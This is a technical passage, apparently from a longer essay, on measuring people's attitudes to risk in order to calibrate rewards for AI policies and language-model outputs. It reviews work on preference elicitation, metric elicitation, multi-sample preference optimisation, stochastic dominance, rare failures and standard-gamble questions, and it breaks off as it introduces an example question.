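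Buffet and colleagues describe two repairs from the literature. One is to refine the rule with criteria from social choice theory, the study of how to combine votes. The other is to find a random mixture of policies that no policy beats more than half the time. Such a mixture always exists, because it is an equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a policy and the winner of the duel wins the game. For the three policies above, the mixture uses the steady policy 21% of the time, the risky one 53% and the long shot 26%. Its average value is about 2.5, which is worse than that of the steady policy alone. This repair gives a definite answer about duels, but it does not address expected utility. Xu and colleagues add that finding such a mixture usually requires handling an exponential number of policies.

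### Finding a person's weights

A developer can avoid these problems by asking people which policy they would rather have. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, argue for this using two policies much like the steady and risky ones above. They prove that relatively few comparisons between policies are enough to find a nearly optimal policy.

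In their setting, every trajectory receives scores on k known objectives, such as travel time, traffic and scenery for a route planner. Each user has an unknown non-negative weight for each objective. A policy's value to the user is the weighted sum of its average scores. The user picks the more valuable of two policies if the difference is larger than a small amount ε, and otherwise reports that they are indistinguishable. There is also a "do nothing" policy, which scores zero on every objective. For a route planner it means staying put, and for a chatbot it means giving no answer. The method then has four steps:

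1. For each objective, the developer computes the policy that does best on that objective alone. The user compares these k policies, and the winner becomes the benchmark. If ε is small enough, the benchmark is worth at least 1/(2k) of the best possible policy.
2. The developer computes further "basis" policies without asking the user anything, until some linear combination of their average scores can reproduce the scores of any policy. Taking the k specialists from the first step might not work, because their scores can be linearly dependent.
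3. The user compares each basis policy with a mixture that uses the benchmark with probability α and does nothing otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the mixture is worth α times as much as the benchmark. A binary search adjusts α until the user can't tell the two options apart. If the basis policy is worth more than the benchmark, the developer dilutes the basis policy instead.
4. Each point of indifference gives a linear equation in the unknown weights. The developer solves the equations and computes the best policy for the resulting weights.

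Here is an example with two objectives. A research assistant's policy P averages 8 for thoroughness and 2 for speed, and policy Q averages 3 and 6. The user prefers P, which becomes the benchmark. If the assistant used P half the time and otherwise returned nothing, the user would prefer Q. At 75%, the user can't decide. With weights w₁ for thoroughness and w₂ for speed, this means

0.75 × (8w₁ + 2w₂) = 3w₁ + 6w₂,

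which gives w₁ = 1.5w₂, or weights of 0.6 and 0.4 if they must sum to 1. P is then worth 5.6 and Q is worth 4.2. The developer can also evaluate policies that the user has never seen. One that averages 7 and 4 is worth 5.8, so it is better than either.

The third step makes this possible because the mixture expresses strength of preference as a probability. It is a form of the standard gamble, which economists use to measure utilities. Because a policy covers every prompt, such comparisons also link the value of one prompt to that of another.

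Shao and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows in proportion to k log(k/ε), only slightly faster than the number of objectives. Their guarantee on the quality of the chosen policy is weaker. In the better of their two bounds, the policy's shortfall from the best one grows with k^(13/6) and with the cube root of ε, so making users a thousand times more discerning would reduce the bound only tenfold. They leave open whether a better dependence on ε is possible.

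These theorems assume an idealised user who never makes a mistake when the difference exceeds ε, and a developer who knows exactly how the environment behaves. They also use a "do nothing" policy that scores zero on every objective. Since all scores and weights are at least zero, no policy can be worse than doing nothing. This is a problem for chatbots, because most people would rather get no answer about two medicines than a dangerous one. However, the mathematics only requires some policy that scores zero on every objective, so a developer could instead use one that always gives the worst answer, and give silence its own score.

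### Showing a policy as a few trajectories

People can't easily judge a policy from its formal definition. Shao and colleagues ask how anyone could tell how safe a car is from a list of its states and actions. They propose showing the user a short list of trajectories with a probability for each, so that the user compares policies as lotteries described in ordinary language. In their example, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and 3 hours the other 10%, when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour.

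A policy may have an enormous number of possible trajectories, but at most k + 1 are enough to reproduce its average scores on all k objectives exactly. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, a result in geometry about weighted averages of points. If a list has more than k + 1 trajectories, the developer can shift probability between them without changing any of the averages until one trajectory has probability zero and drops out. Repeating this shortens the list to k + 1. Shao and colleagues extend the trajectories one step at a time and remove the surplus after each step, which avoids starting from every possible trajectory. The policy could actually produce every trajectory that remains. The exact averages also account for rare crashes that a small random sample would probably miss.

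The short list preserves averages but not the spread of outcomes. Suppose there is one objective, and a policy's return is 0 with probability 0.1, 5 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.1. Its average is 5. Moving all the probability to the middle keeps the average the same, and so does moving it all to the two extremes. Either result is a valid list. Now consider a person whose utility is the square root of the return, and who is therefore wary of risk:

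| What the person sees | Average return | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| The full policy: 0 (10%), 5 (80%), 10 (10%) | 5 | 2.11 |
| A single trajectory worth 5 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Trajectories worth 0 and 10, each 50% | 5 | 1.58 |

If the alternative were a certain return of 4, with a utility of 2, this person would choose the full policy, but they would turn it down if shown the list with two extremes. Someone who cared only about the average would give the same answer in all three cases, which is why the method works for linear preferences. But a developer who wants to measure curvature can't assume that preferences are linear in return, so the short list could be seriously misleading.

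The airport example shows how easily linearity can fail. Driving takes 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 180 = 54 minutes on average, so a traveller who cared only about average time would drive, but one with a plane to catch might well take the subway. If the route planner also scored scenery or cost, the method could fit the choice of the subway only by giving one of them the wrong weight.

Curved utilities also complicate planning. Buffet and colleagues note that, when risk matters, the best policy for a whole task may include a plan for the later steps that would not be best if those steps were a separate task. The right action can depend on how well the run has gone so far. A developer can usually handle this by adding the reward accumulated so far to the state description.

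Making each kind of outcome an objective is a simple way to use Shao and colleagues' method without assuming linearity in return. In the medical example, the first objective would be 1 for an excellent answer and 0 otherwise, and the second would be 1 for an adequate answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer would score zero on both, so a policy that always gave harmful answers could replace "do nothing". A policy's average scores would then be its probabilities of giving excellent and adequate answers, and their weighted sum would be its expected utility. For the cautious person, the weights would be in the ratio 1 to 0.99. A list of three trajectories would preserve the probability of every kind of outcome, but not differences between outcomes of the same kind. However, each additional kind of outcome requires its own search.

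### Comparing classifiers by their errors

Metric elicitation, a method from another branch of machine learning, already describes systems in this way. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to help people decide what a classifier should optimise. A classifier that screens a patient for cancer can detect a cancer, miss one, raise a false alarm or correctly give the all-clear. A confusion matrix is a table of how often each of these four outcomes happens. For a randomly chosen patient, the matrix is a lottery over the outcomes, so choosing between two matrices is choosing between two lotteries.

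In the simplest version, the person values a classifier at

a × (rate of correct all-clears) + (1 − a) × (rate of detected cancers),

with a between 0 and 1. Both rates are shares of all patients. The best classifier for this person flags a patient whenever the estimated probability of cancer is at least a, just as the emergency doctor studied by Laidlaw and Russell treats patients above a threshold. Finding the person's values therefore means finding their favourite threshold.

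As the threshold increases from 0 to 1, the classifier's value to the person rises to a single peak and then falls. The algorithm picks five evenly spaced thresholds and asks the person to compare each neighbouring pair of classifiers. These four answers show which half of the range contains the peak, and the algorithm repeats the process in that half. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If people can give wrong answers about classifiers of nearly equal value, the error in the weights grows with the square root of the difference they fail to notice. In simulations with eight invented metrics, the method recovered every weight to within 0.01.

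The 2019 paper also covers ratios such as the F₁ score, a common summary of a classifier's accuracy, and *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends the approach to quadratic functions of the rates. These metrics can be reasonable goals for a classifier, but they are generally not expected utilities. The value of a mixture of two classifiers would no longer be the average of their values, and a person who ranked lotteries this way would usually violate the independence axiom. The linear version is the relevant one for calibrating a reward that a developer intends to average.

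In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested the linear version on ten people aged 25 to 28. Five had no knowledge of machine learning, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare. The researchers trained a model on half of a breast cancer dataset with 699 cases and created classifiers by varying its threshold. Participants saw two confusion matrices side by side, each as a flow chart and a bar chart with figures out of 100 patients, and clicked on the one they preferred. The search stopped when the remaining range was no wider than 0.05, which takes five rounds of halving. Participants then compared 15 random pairs without knowing that these tested the result.

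In the table below, the ratio, (1 − a)/a, is the implied severity of a missed cancer relative to a false alarm. Agreement is the share of the 15 test choices that the person's estimated weights predicted correctly.

| Weight a | Participants | Implied cost ratio | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 2 | 31 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 3 | 7 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 0.141 | 3 | 6 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 1 | 2 | 73% |
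| 0.359 | 1 | 1.8 | 87% |

All ten participants said in interviews that missing cancers was the worse mistake. None could say with full confidence how much worse, yet their choices implied ratios from about 2 to 31. Asking only which mistake was worse would have hidden these differences. Participants also agreed that comparing two matrices was easier than putting a number on how bad each mistake was. This is encouraging for lottery questions because it suggests that people with little relevant training can make choices that reveal a tradeoff they struggle to state.

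Average agreement was 91%, but Ali and colleagues point out that they had no baseline to compare this with. Random pairs may include many easy choices, and a crude rule such as always picking the classifier that misses fewer cancers might also have predicted most of the answers. The participants were not doctors, and nothing depended on their choices. Some asked for a description of the financial and emotional consequences of each error, which suggests they weren't sure what outcomes they were choosing between.

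The search was also too coarse for extreme preferences. After five halvings, the remaining range is about 0.03 wide, so an estimate of 0.031 could reflect any value from about 0.016 to 0.047, with cost ratios from 63 down to 20. The same problem would arise for the cautious person in the medical example, who values an adequate answer at 0.99. The search might not distinguish 0.99 from 0.97, although the first means accepting a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful answer and the second a 3 in 100 chance.

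The format could be used for more than classifiers. A developer could show people that, out of 100 answers about medicines, one assistant gives 80 excellent and 20 harmful ones, while another gives 100 adequate ones. The main extra work would be sorting outputs into categories so that people value the outputs within each category about equally, since "adequate" covers a much wider range of cases than "false alarm".

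### Comparing groups of runs

Another option is to show people several runs of each policy. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) did this with simulated robots that search houses for objects. They trained one policy that takes the weights of five objectives as input: time efficiency, path efficiency, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and safety. To adapt the robot to a user, the developer only has to estimate that user's weights. In "group trajectory comparison", the user sees two groups of runs, with different weights for each group, and picks the better group. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights.

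Hwang and colleagues collected choices for five scenarios, such as a user who urgently needs to find something. They compared the estimated weights with weights that experts chose, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. They also showed people a scenario with two trajectories and recorded how often people chose the trajectory produced for that scenario.

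| Method | Questions | Runs watched | Similarity to experts' weights | Correct trajectory chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single runs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| Single runs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 | not reported |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 58.8% |

For the same number of runs watched, groups of two did far better than single runs, and slightly better than even ten times as many single runs. The improvement in the last column is 9.8 percentage points, which Hwang and colleagues report as a relative gain of 17.8%. Guessing would be right half the time, so even 65% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

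The baseline makes the gain in similarity look too large. If the five weights are non-negative, setting them all equal gives a similarity of at least 0.447 to the correct weights, whatever those are. Fifty comparisons of single runs therefore produced worse weights than this guess, which requires no questions. The group method also processed the answers differently, ruling out weights as it went along, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the benefit came from watching several runs at once.

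It is also unclear what the participants meant by "better". In their theoretical analysis, Hwang and colleagues apply the duel rule on a small scale. They match each run in one group with a run in the other, and prefer the group that has the better run in more than a fixed share, above one half, of the pairs. Take five runs of the risky policy from earlier, three worth 4 and two worth 0, and five runs of the steady policy, each worth 3. The risky group has the better run in three of the five pairs, which is enough if the required share is 55%, although its total value is 12 and the steady group's is 15. The participants may have compared runs in pairs like this, or they may have judged each group as a whole and given more weight to its worst run. Their answers are consistent with both methods, and the analysis assumes linear preferences in any case. A developer who wants to learn about curvature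 should state the choice explicitly, for example by asking which of the two policies the person would want to handle their next request.

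## Comparing sets of model outputs

A set of outputs from a language model corresponds to a group of runs. To compare two models, a developer draws several responses to the same prompt from each, shows people the two sets side by side and asks which is better. This takes less preparation than comparing policies through objectives and weights, since the developer needs only samples. But people can interpret a set in at least three ways, and the meaning of their choice depends on which interpretation they use.

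### Lotteries, bundles and populations

Suppose one model gives four excellent answers and one harmful answer about the two medicines, while another gives five adequate ones. Which set is better depends on how the answers will be used.

| Reading | What happens to the five answers | What the first set offers |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | One user gets one of them at random | An 80% chance of an excellent answer and a 20% chance of a harmful one |
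| Bundle | One user gets all five | Four detailed warnings and one answer that contradicts them |
| Population | Five users get one each | Four well-informed users and one in danger |

The cautious person from the medical example would turn down the lottery, because they want at least a 99% chance of the excellent answer. They might still take the bundle, since someone who reads all five answers can see that one contradicts the rest and ask a pharmacist. In the population case, one user will certainly get dangerous advice, so the person has to weigh the harm to that user against what the other four gain.

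The vNM theorem is about gambles in which a single outcome occurs, so it applies directly only when the sets are read as lotteries. Comparing populations gives the same information if the person values a population by adding up the utilities of its members. For the cautious person, the first set would then be worth 4 and the second 5 × 0.99 = 4.95, which matches their ranking of the lotteries. But people may also care about how outcomes are spread across users. Bundles are even less like lotteries, because the value of one answer depends on which others come with it.

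Researchers who train models on sets have mostly treated the sets as bundles or populations. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, 2025) compare two sets of five suggestions for improving urban transport and judge the more varied set better. That makes sense for someone who will read all five suggestions, but not for someone who will get only one. Li, Singh and Grover (*PopAlign*, 2024) study populations. They asked an image generator for 100 pictures of a doctor and 100 of an engineer, and got 6 women among the doctors and none among the engineers. No single picture shows this bias. Yao, Cai and colleagues (*No Preference Left Behind*, 2024) want a model's answers to a contested question, such as whether foreign goods are good for the country, to vary in the same proportions as opinions in a given group. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell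 (*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, 2025) report that standard training works against this by making models overweight majority opinions, and they attribute the effect to the KL penalty.

### Why a taste for variety is not an expected utility

Wang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a software engineer. There is no reason to prefer a picture of a woman to one of a man, or the reverse, but people can reasonably prefer a mixed set to a set of only men or only women. The same is true of a request for a random digit, where 3 is no better than 5, but a model that always answers 7 has failed.

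No utility function over single outputs can produce such a preference. Let u(W) be the utility of a picture of a woman and u(M) that of a picture of a man. If the user gets one picture at random from a set in which a share p are women, the expected utility is

p · u(W) + (1 − p) · u(M),

which always lies between u(M) and u(W). For an even mixture to beat both uniform sets, the average of the two utilities would have to be greater than each of them, which is impossible. If the two utilities are equal, every mixture is worth the same. If one is higher, the best set contains only that kind of picture. Anyone who is indifferent between the two pictures but strictly prefers a mixture therefore violates the independence axiom, if we treat the set as a lottery over pictures.

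This doesn't make the preference unreasonable, because the preference concerns the composition of the set. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* that diversity depends on relationships among samples, so scoring each sample separately can't capture it. We could apply the vNM theorem to lotteries over whole sets, but this would give a reward for sets, whereas RLHF averages a reward for single outputs.

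Ye and colleagues, who work on generators of molecules and proteins, score the utility of each candidate separately from the diversity of the set. Their method divides the diversity score among the candidates according to how much diversity the set would lose without each one. The final reward is a weighted average of utility and diversity. A chatbot developer could also score the two separately and use lottery questions only for utility. If annotators choose some sets for their variety, fitting an expected-utility model will treat those choices as evidence about the value of individual outputs, and the estimated curvature may be wrong.

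### Multi-sample preference optimisation

Wang, Zhao and colleagues train models on sets by changing the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO treats the policy itself as a reward model, with

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

as the reward of output y, up to a constant for each prompt. Here π_ref is the reference policy. DPO's loss has the same form as a reward model's, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The multi-sample version, mDPO, replaces each reward with the average over a set:

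−log σ(average r in the preferred set − average r in the rejected set).

A second method, mIPO, makes the same change to identity preference optimisation (IPO), which pushes the difference in reward towards a fixed target instead of making it as large as possible.

The mDPO loss happens to be the right one for lottery questions. Suppose people maximise expected utility with logistic errors, and know that they will receive one output drawn at random from the set they choose. Then the difference between the sets' average utilities determines how often they choose each set, and minimising the mDPO loss would estimate those utilities.

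Comparing average rewards is less suitable for variety. Suppose every preferred set has 50% women and every rejected set has 6%. The difference in average reward is then 0.44 × (r(W) − r(M)), and the loss keeps falling as r(W) − r(M) grows. Training to the end would produce a model that draws only women. A balanced result therefore requires something more, such as stopping early or including rejected sets that contain too many women. In an experiment on random numbers, Wang, Zhao and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for reproducing the preferred outputs. Without it, the model tended to pick numbers outside the requested range.

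That experiment trained Llama 3-8B, a small open model, on about 3,000 pairs of sets. In each pair, the numbers were spread evenly in the preferred set and unevenly in the other. On 100 test prompts, mDPO gave a more even distribution than DPO 80% of the time, and mIPO gave a more even one than IPO 95% of the time. The table shows the results of two other experiments, one with sets of six images and one with sets of five stories. The diversity index is the chance that two randomly chosen images show people of different genders or races.

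| Measure | DPO | mDPO | IPO | mIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender diversity of images (at most 0.5) | 0.283 | 0.353 | not tested | not tested |
| Racial diversity of images | 0.447 | 0.516 | not tested | not tested |
| Quality of stories, out of 14 | 10.57 | 11.48 | 10.62 | 10.81 |
| Distance from an even mix of genres (lower is better) | 0.170 | 0.142 | 0.125 | 0.050 |

Comparing sets of outputs improved results on every measure, but much of the gain in the image experiment didn't require sets. The untrained generator scored 0.110 for gender, so ordinary DPO had already achieved most of the improvement. Training only on the preferred images, without any comparisons, gave a score of 0.318.

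The researchers constructed the preferred sets themselves, and nobody was asked to choose between sets. For each occupation, Wang, Zhao and colleagues generated a preferred set with one image for every combination of two genders and three races. For the stories, they told Llama 3-8B to write in five different genres and took the rejected sets from Llama 2-7B, an older model that received no such instruction. The preferred sets therefore differed from the rejected ones in quality as well as variety. Li and colleagues made their preferred sets by adding words such as "female" or "Asian" to the prompts, because ordinary sampling would rarely have produced such sets. If 6% of pictures show women, a set of ten contains exactly five women about once in 7,000 tries.

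Li and colleagues asked people to judge images in sets of five. People generally rated the trained model as fairer than the original and about equal in quality. The measured gap between actual and ideal gender shares fell from 0.417 to 0.184. If the ideal is an even split, the shares moved from about 80–20 to 63–37. The ratings are evidence about what people want from a population of images, but they don't show which risks people would take with a single image.

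The last experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues comes closer to ranking policies. They took five responses per prompt from Llama 3-8B and five from Llama 3-70B, and always labelled the larger model's set as preferred. Such labels are more reliable for sets than for individual pairs, where they are often wrong because the weaker model sometimes gives the better response. The more responses each set contains, the more likely the better model's set is to have the higher total quality.

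The risky policy from the previous section (4 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0) wins 60% of single comparisons with the steady one (always 3). If people compared totals, it would win only 34% of comparisons between sets of five and 5% between sets of twenty. Large sets can therefore correct the bias of win rates, provided people add up the utilities instead of judging by which set has more winners.

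Models trained on sets did better than those trained on single pairs in this experiment, and larger sets mostly gave better results. But when GPT-4o labelled the pairs of sets to simulate labels without noise, training on sets had no advantage. The benefit seems to have come from averaging out wrong labels, which is useful but isn't evidence about attitudes to risk.

### Stochastic dominance

Some pairs of lotteries can't reveal curvature however carefully people answer. Suppose one policy gives excellent, adequate and harmful answers 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, and another gives them 30%, 50% and 20% of the time. The first has a better chance of an excellent answer, 50% against 30%, and also a better chance of an answer that is at least adequate, 90% against 80%. With utilities of 1 and 0 for the excellent and harmful answers, its lead in expected utility is

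(0.5 + 0.4 · u(B)) − (0.3 + 0.5 · u(B)) = 0.2 − 0.1 · u(B),

which is positive for every u(B) between 0 and 1. The cautious person and someone who enjoys risk would both choose the first policy.

One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every level of quality, its chance of reaching at least that level is equal or higher. Equivalently, every quantile of the first lottery is at least as good as the same quantile of the second. For example, the cut-off for the worst 10% of outputs is at least as good. One lottery dominates another if and only if every increasing utility function ranks it at least as high. Choices between such lotteries can therefore confirm how an annotator orders the outcomes, or expose inattention, but they don't reveal the curvature of the annotator's utility function.

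A question is informative only if neither of its two lotteries dominates the other. The earlier choice between a guaranteed adequate answer and a gamble with an 80% chance of the excellent one meets this condition, because the gamble has a better chance of excellence but a worse chance of being at least adequate.

Checking for dominance can also reduce the number of questions the developer has to ask. The check requires only the order of the outputs, which people's comparisons of single outputs can provide. If one policy dominates another on every prompt separately, it is at least as good regardless of the curvature or how much each prompt matters, so the developer can discard the other without asking anyone about risk.

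Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, turned dominance into a training objective. Their method can work with separate collections of good and bad responses, which needn't answer the same prompts. It has three steps:

1. Score each response by the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.
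2. Sort the good and bad responses by score, and match the lowest good score with the lowest bad one, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce a penalty that is largest where a good score falls below the bad score matched with it.

If the good responses score 3, 1 and 2 and the bad ones 2.5, 0 and 1, the sorted pairs are 1 and 0, 2 and 1, and 3 and 2.5. The good score is higher in every pair, so the good scores dominate, even though one bad response scores higher than two of the good ones. The name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the least cost. For scores on a line and a convex cost, matching them in sorted order minimizes the total cost. As *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) notes, the objective is a relaxation of dominance, so training reduces violations but may not remove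 them all.

Melnyk and colleagues applied the method to Merlinite-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, the method raised the model's score from 17.1% to 31.3%, while DPO raised it to 27.4%. Results on six other benchmarks were similar for all methods. The objective evidently works as a training signal, but the scores it sorts are the policy's own probability ratios, and Melnyk and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between distributions.

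Sorting also mixes prompts, so the method can match a medical answer with a poem. Dominance across a mixture of prompts can therefore depend on each prompt's separate constant, which people's preferences don't determine.

### Rare outputs

Small sets also misrepresent how often rare failures occur. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, about 98% of sets of 20 outputs won't contain it (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98). In the other 2%, it makes up at least 1 in 20 outputs, so annotators see it at 50 or more times its true rate.

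Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time and an excellent one otherwise. The cautious person should prefer a model that always gives adequate answers, because 0.98 is less than 0.99. But 67% of sets of 20 answers from the risky model contain no harmful answer. Cautious annotators who judged only what they saw would choose the risky model whenever they were shown one of these sets, so it would win about two-thirds of the votes however many people took part. Training on batches has a similar weakness. Melnyk and colleagues could fit 35 samples on each processor, and a type of response that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the data is missing from 97% of batches of that size.

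One solution is to make the set the lottery, by telling annotators that a user will get one of these 20 answers, chosen at random with equal probability. The stated probabilities are then exact, and the developer should use them in the fit instead of the model's own rates. However, 20 outputs can express probabilities only in steps of 5%. If the cautious person rejects a set with one harmful answer, we learn only that u(B) is above 0.95. To distinguish 0.97 from 0.99, we need a gamble with a 98% chance of success. That requires 50 outputs, and few annotators would read them all.

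A more practical approach is to state the probabilities, as Shao and colleagues do with their weighted trajectories. The developer can then oversample rare cases and label how often they occur. Annotators might see three typical answers marked "999 in 1,000" and three harmful ones marked "1 in 1,000". They can examine the failure closely without guessing how often it happens.

The developer must measure that rate first. About 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. 100,000 samples would contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. At this scale a classifier has to find them, and if it wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, the rate will appear to double. Discarding unclear cases can also distort the estimate. Li and colleagues dropped pictures that their classifier couldn't judge, such as astronauts in helmets. That is reasonable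 when building training sets, but a developer who ignored every ambiguous medical answer could seriously underestimate the risk.

Even with accurate labels, the two formats may not give the same utilities, because people can treat rare events differently when they learn about them from samples than when they read the probabilities.

### One draw or millions

A deployed model may answer millions of prompts, so it might seem more natural to ask people about many draws than about one. The number of draws can affect their answers, because people often accept more risk when a gamble is repeated. In a famous example from *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recounts offering colleagues a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One declined because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. Over 100 bets, the average gain is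 $5,000 and the chance of losing any money is less than 1 in 2,000, although the largest possible loss is $10,000.

Samuelson proved that this combination is inconsistent with expected utility if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the sequence could lead to. After 99 bets, whatever the results, he would refuse the last one, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same argument, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The condition is needed because someone who would accept the single bet once they were richer might rationally accept a long sequence, and Samuelson warned against applying the theorem more widely. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, notes that some behavioural researchers instead think the mistake is refusing a long series of good bets.

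The colleague's reasoning resembles the duel rule for policies, because he focused on his chance of coming out ahead. Samuelson pointed out that such a rule would also favour a bet that wins a million dollars with probability 0.51 and loses a million with probability 0.49, and that it can produce preference cycles.

Later experiments confirmed that many people share the colleague's intuition. Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, found that people sometimes reject a gamble once but accept it repeatedly. But when one gamble was singled out from a larger collection, people tended to judge it on its own. Physicians also chose differently when they considered cases one by one than when they considered them together. Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, found that the way a gamble is described affects choices even when the number of plays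 is fixed. Many people who declined a repeated gamble accepted it after seeing the distribution of total winnings. Workers also put more of their retirement savings into stocks when they saw long-term returns rather than one-year returns.

Describing many draws doesn't make people's choices fully consistent. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* reports seven studies with 2,391 participants. One pattern it examined was the certainty effect, an extra preference for sure outcomes that violates the independence axiom. Repetition weakened this effect but did not remove it, and encouraging people to think about the long run made no reliable difference.

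Repetition makes money gambles more attractive because the winnings and losses go to the same person, so gains on some bets cover losses on others. Harm from a chatbot usually can't be pooled like this. An excellent answer to one user doesn't help another who has taken a dangerous combination of medicines. Samuelson made a related point about insurance. Insuring more ships adds to the total risk, and dividing each risk among more people protects the owners. He thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. But a developer can't divide the harm from a medical answer into small inconveniences for many users.

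Large numbers make the total more predictable. If a model answers 10 million prompts and fails once in 1,000, there will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300 failures. But if the value of a population is the sum of its members' utilities, the policy with the higher expected utility for one user also has the higher expected total for 10 million, so a policy that is too risky for one user is still too risky when many people use it. If annotators accept it only when they see it as millions of draws, they may be treating the outcomes like money in a single account, and the estimated u(B) will be too low. Pooling is more reasonable when one person asks for a thousand small pieces of code and a bad answer wastes a few minutes, since the time saved and lost adds up for that person.

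The prediction about total failures also assumes that failures are independent. If a model has learned a false fact about the two medicines, everyone who asks may get the same harmful answer. A 10% chance that all users get bad advice gives each user the same lottery as a model that independently gives each user bad advice 10% of the time. Someone who adds up utilities would be indifferent between the two, but many people would find the first much worse. To find out, a developer would have to offer lotteries over whole populations and state that the failures happen together.

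## Writing gamble questions about model outputs

One choice between two lotteries shows only which one a person values more. To measure a utility, economists adjust one part of a lottery until the person has no preference between the two. The two lotteries then have equal expected utilities, and solving that equation gives the unknown utility.

Gamble questions are harder to replace with seemingly simpler ratings from 0 to 100 because, as Wakker and Deneffe (1996) argue in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, such ratings have no theoretical link to choices between gambles. Someone who follows expected utility perfectly could still rate answers by any increasing function of their utilities. The ratings would then have an unknown curvature, which is the problem developers already have with Bradley–Terry scores.

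### Four ways to find a point of indifference

Wakker and Deneffe compare their new procedure with three existing ones. In the table, A, B and C are the excellent, adequate and harmful medical answers, with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The other letters stand for outcomes such as sums of money.

| Procedure | One option | The other option | What changes | Result at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | B for certain | A with probability p, otherwise C | p | u(B) = p |
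| Certainty equivalent | X for certain | A with probability p, otherwise C | X | u(X) = p |
| Lottery equivalent | B with probability q, otherwise C | A with probability p, otherwise C | p | u(B) = p / q |
| Tradeoff | x with probability p, otherwise R | X with probability p, otherwise r | X | u(X) − u(x) = (u(R) − u(r)) · (1 − p) / p |

The standard gamble keeps the outcomes fixed and changes only a probability, so it works with any outcomes that people can understand. The certainty-equivalent method fixes the probability and changes the certain outcome, which is easy with money. If someone values an even chance of £100 or nothing as much as £40, then £40 has a utility of 0.5 on a scale where £0 is 0 and £100 is 1. Asking the same question about £0 and £40, and then about £40 and £100, gives the sums with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. People only have to think about a 50% probability. But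 a developer can't improve a medical answer by tiny amounts until it is worth exactly as much as an even chance of A or C.

McCord and de Neufville introduced the lottery-equivalent method in 1986. It compares a chance p of A with a chance q of B, where the outcome is otherwise C. Neither option is certain, so the method avoids the special attraction that sure outcomes have for many people. It suits text, but it can make the interesting differences hard to see. If q is 50%, the cautious person from the medical example is indifferent when p is 49.5%, and someone with u(B) = 0.97 is indifferent when p is 48.5%. In a standard gamble, they would accept a 1% and a 3% chance of harm respectively, which are much easier to tell apart. *Equal Tails* proposes giving all the options in a comparison the same range of outcomes. For the medical answers, a developer could add the same small chances of A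 and C to both options. Under the independence axiom, this would not change the point of indifference.

Wakker and Deneffe designed their tradeoff method for people who misjudge probabilities or don't know them. In one experiment, participants imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation without knowing which disease it was. The common operation would give them 6 years of life with the first disease and 5 with the second. The new operation would give them only 2 years with the second disease, and they were asked how many years it would have to give with the first for the two operations to be equally good. The average answer was 11.3. The researchers then asked the question three more times, each time replacing the common operation's years for the first disease with the person's previous answer, and the average answers were 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5.

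Each step made up for the same loss, so for each person all four steps must add the same utility. The steps grew from 5.3 years to 8.4, so later years were worth less. The probability p affects every step equally, so it cancels when the researchers compare steps. Participants therefore didn't need to know the exact chance of each disease, and a developer could describe an outcome as happening "probably", provided people read the word the same way every time.

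However, the method needs a series of outcomes, each better than the last. Wakker and Deneffe had to drop four participants because no number of years would have satisfied them in the last question. With text, the better outcomes would run out immediately, since no answer about the medicines is much better than A. A developer could use lotteries between A and C as the missing intermediate outcomes, because the method allows outcomes that are themselves uncertain. But people would then have to judge stated probabilities again, so the method would lose its main advantage.

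The standard gamble is therefore the natural starting point for text outputs. Researchers have used it for money, years of life and whole life situations. Using it on a language model's answers is a proposal, and the medical and poem questions below are illustrations without data from annotators.

### Halving the interval

An annotator would first read all three answers in full, and then a question such as this:

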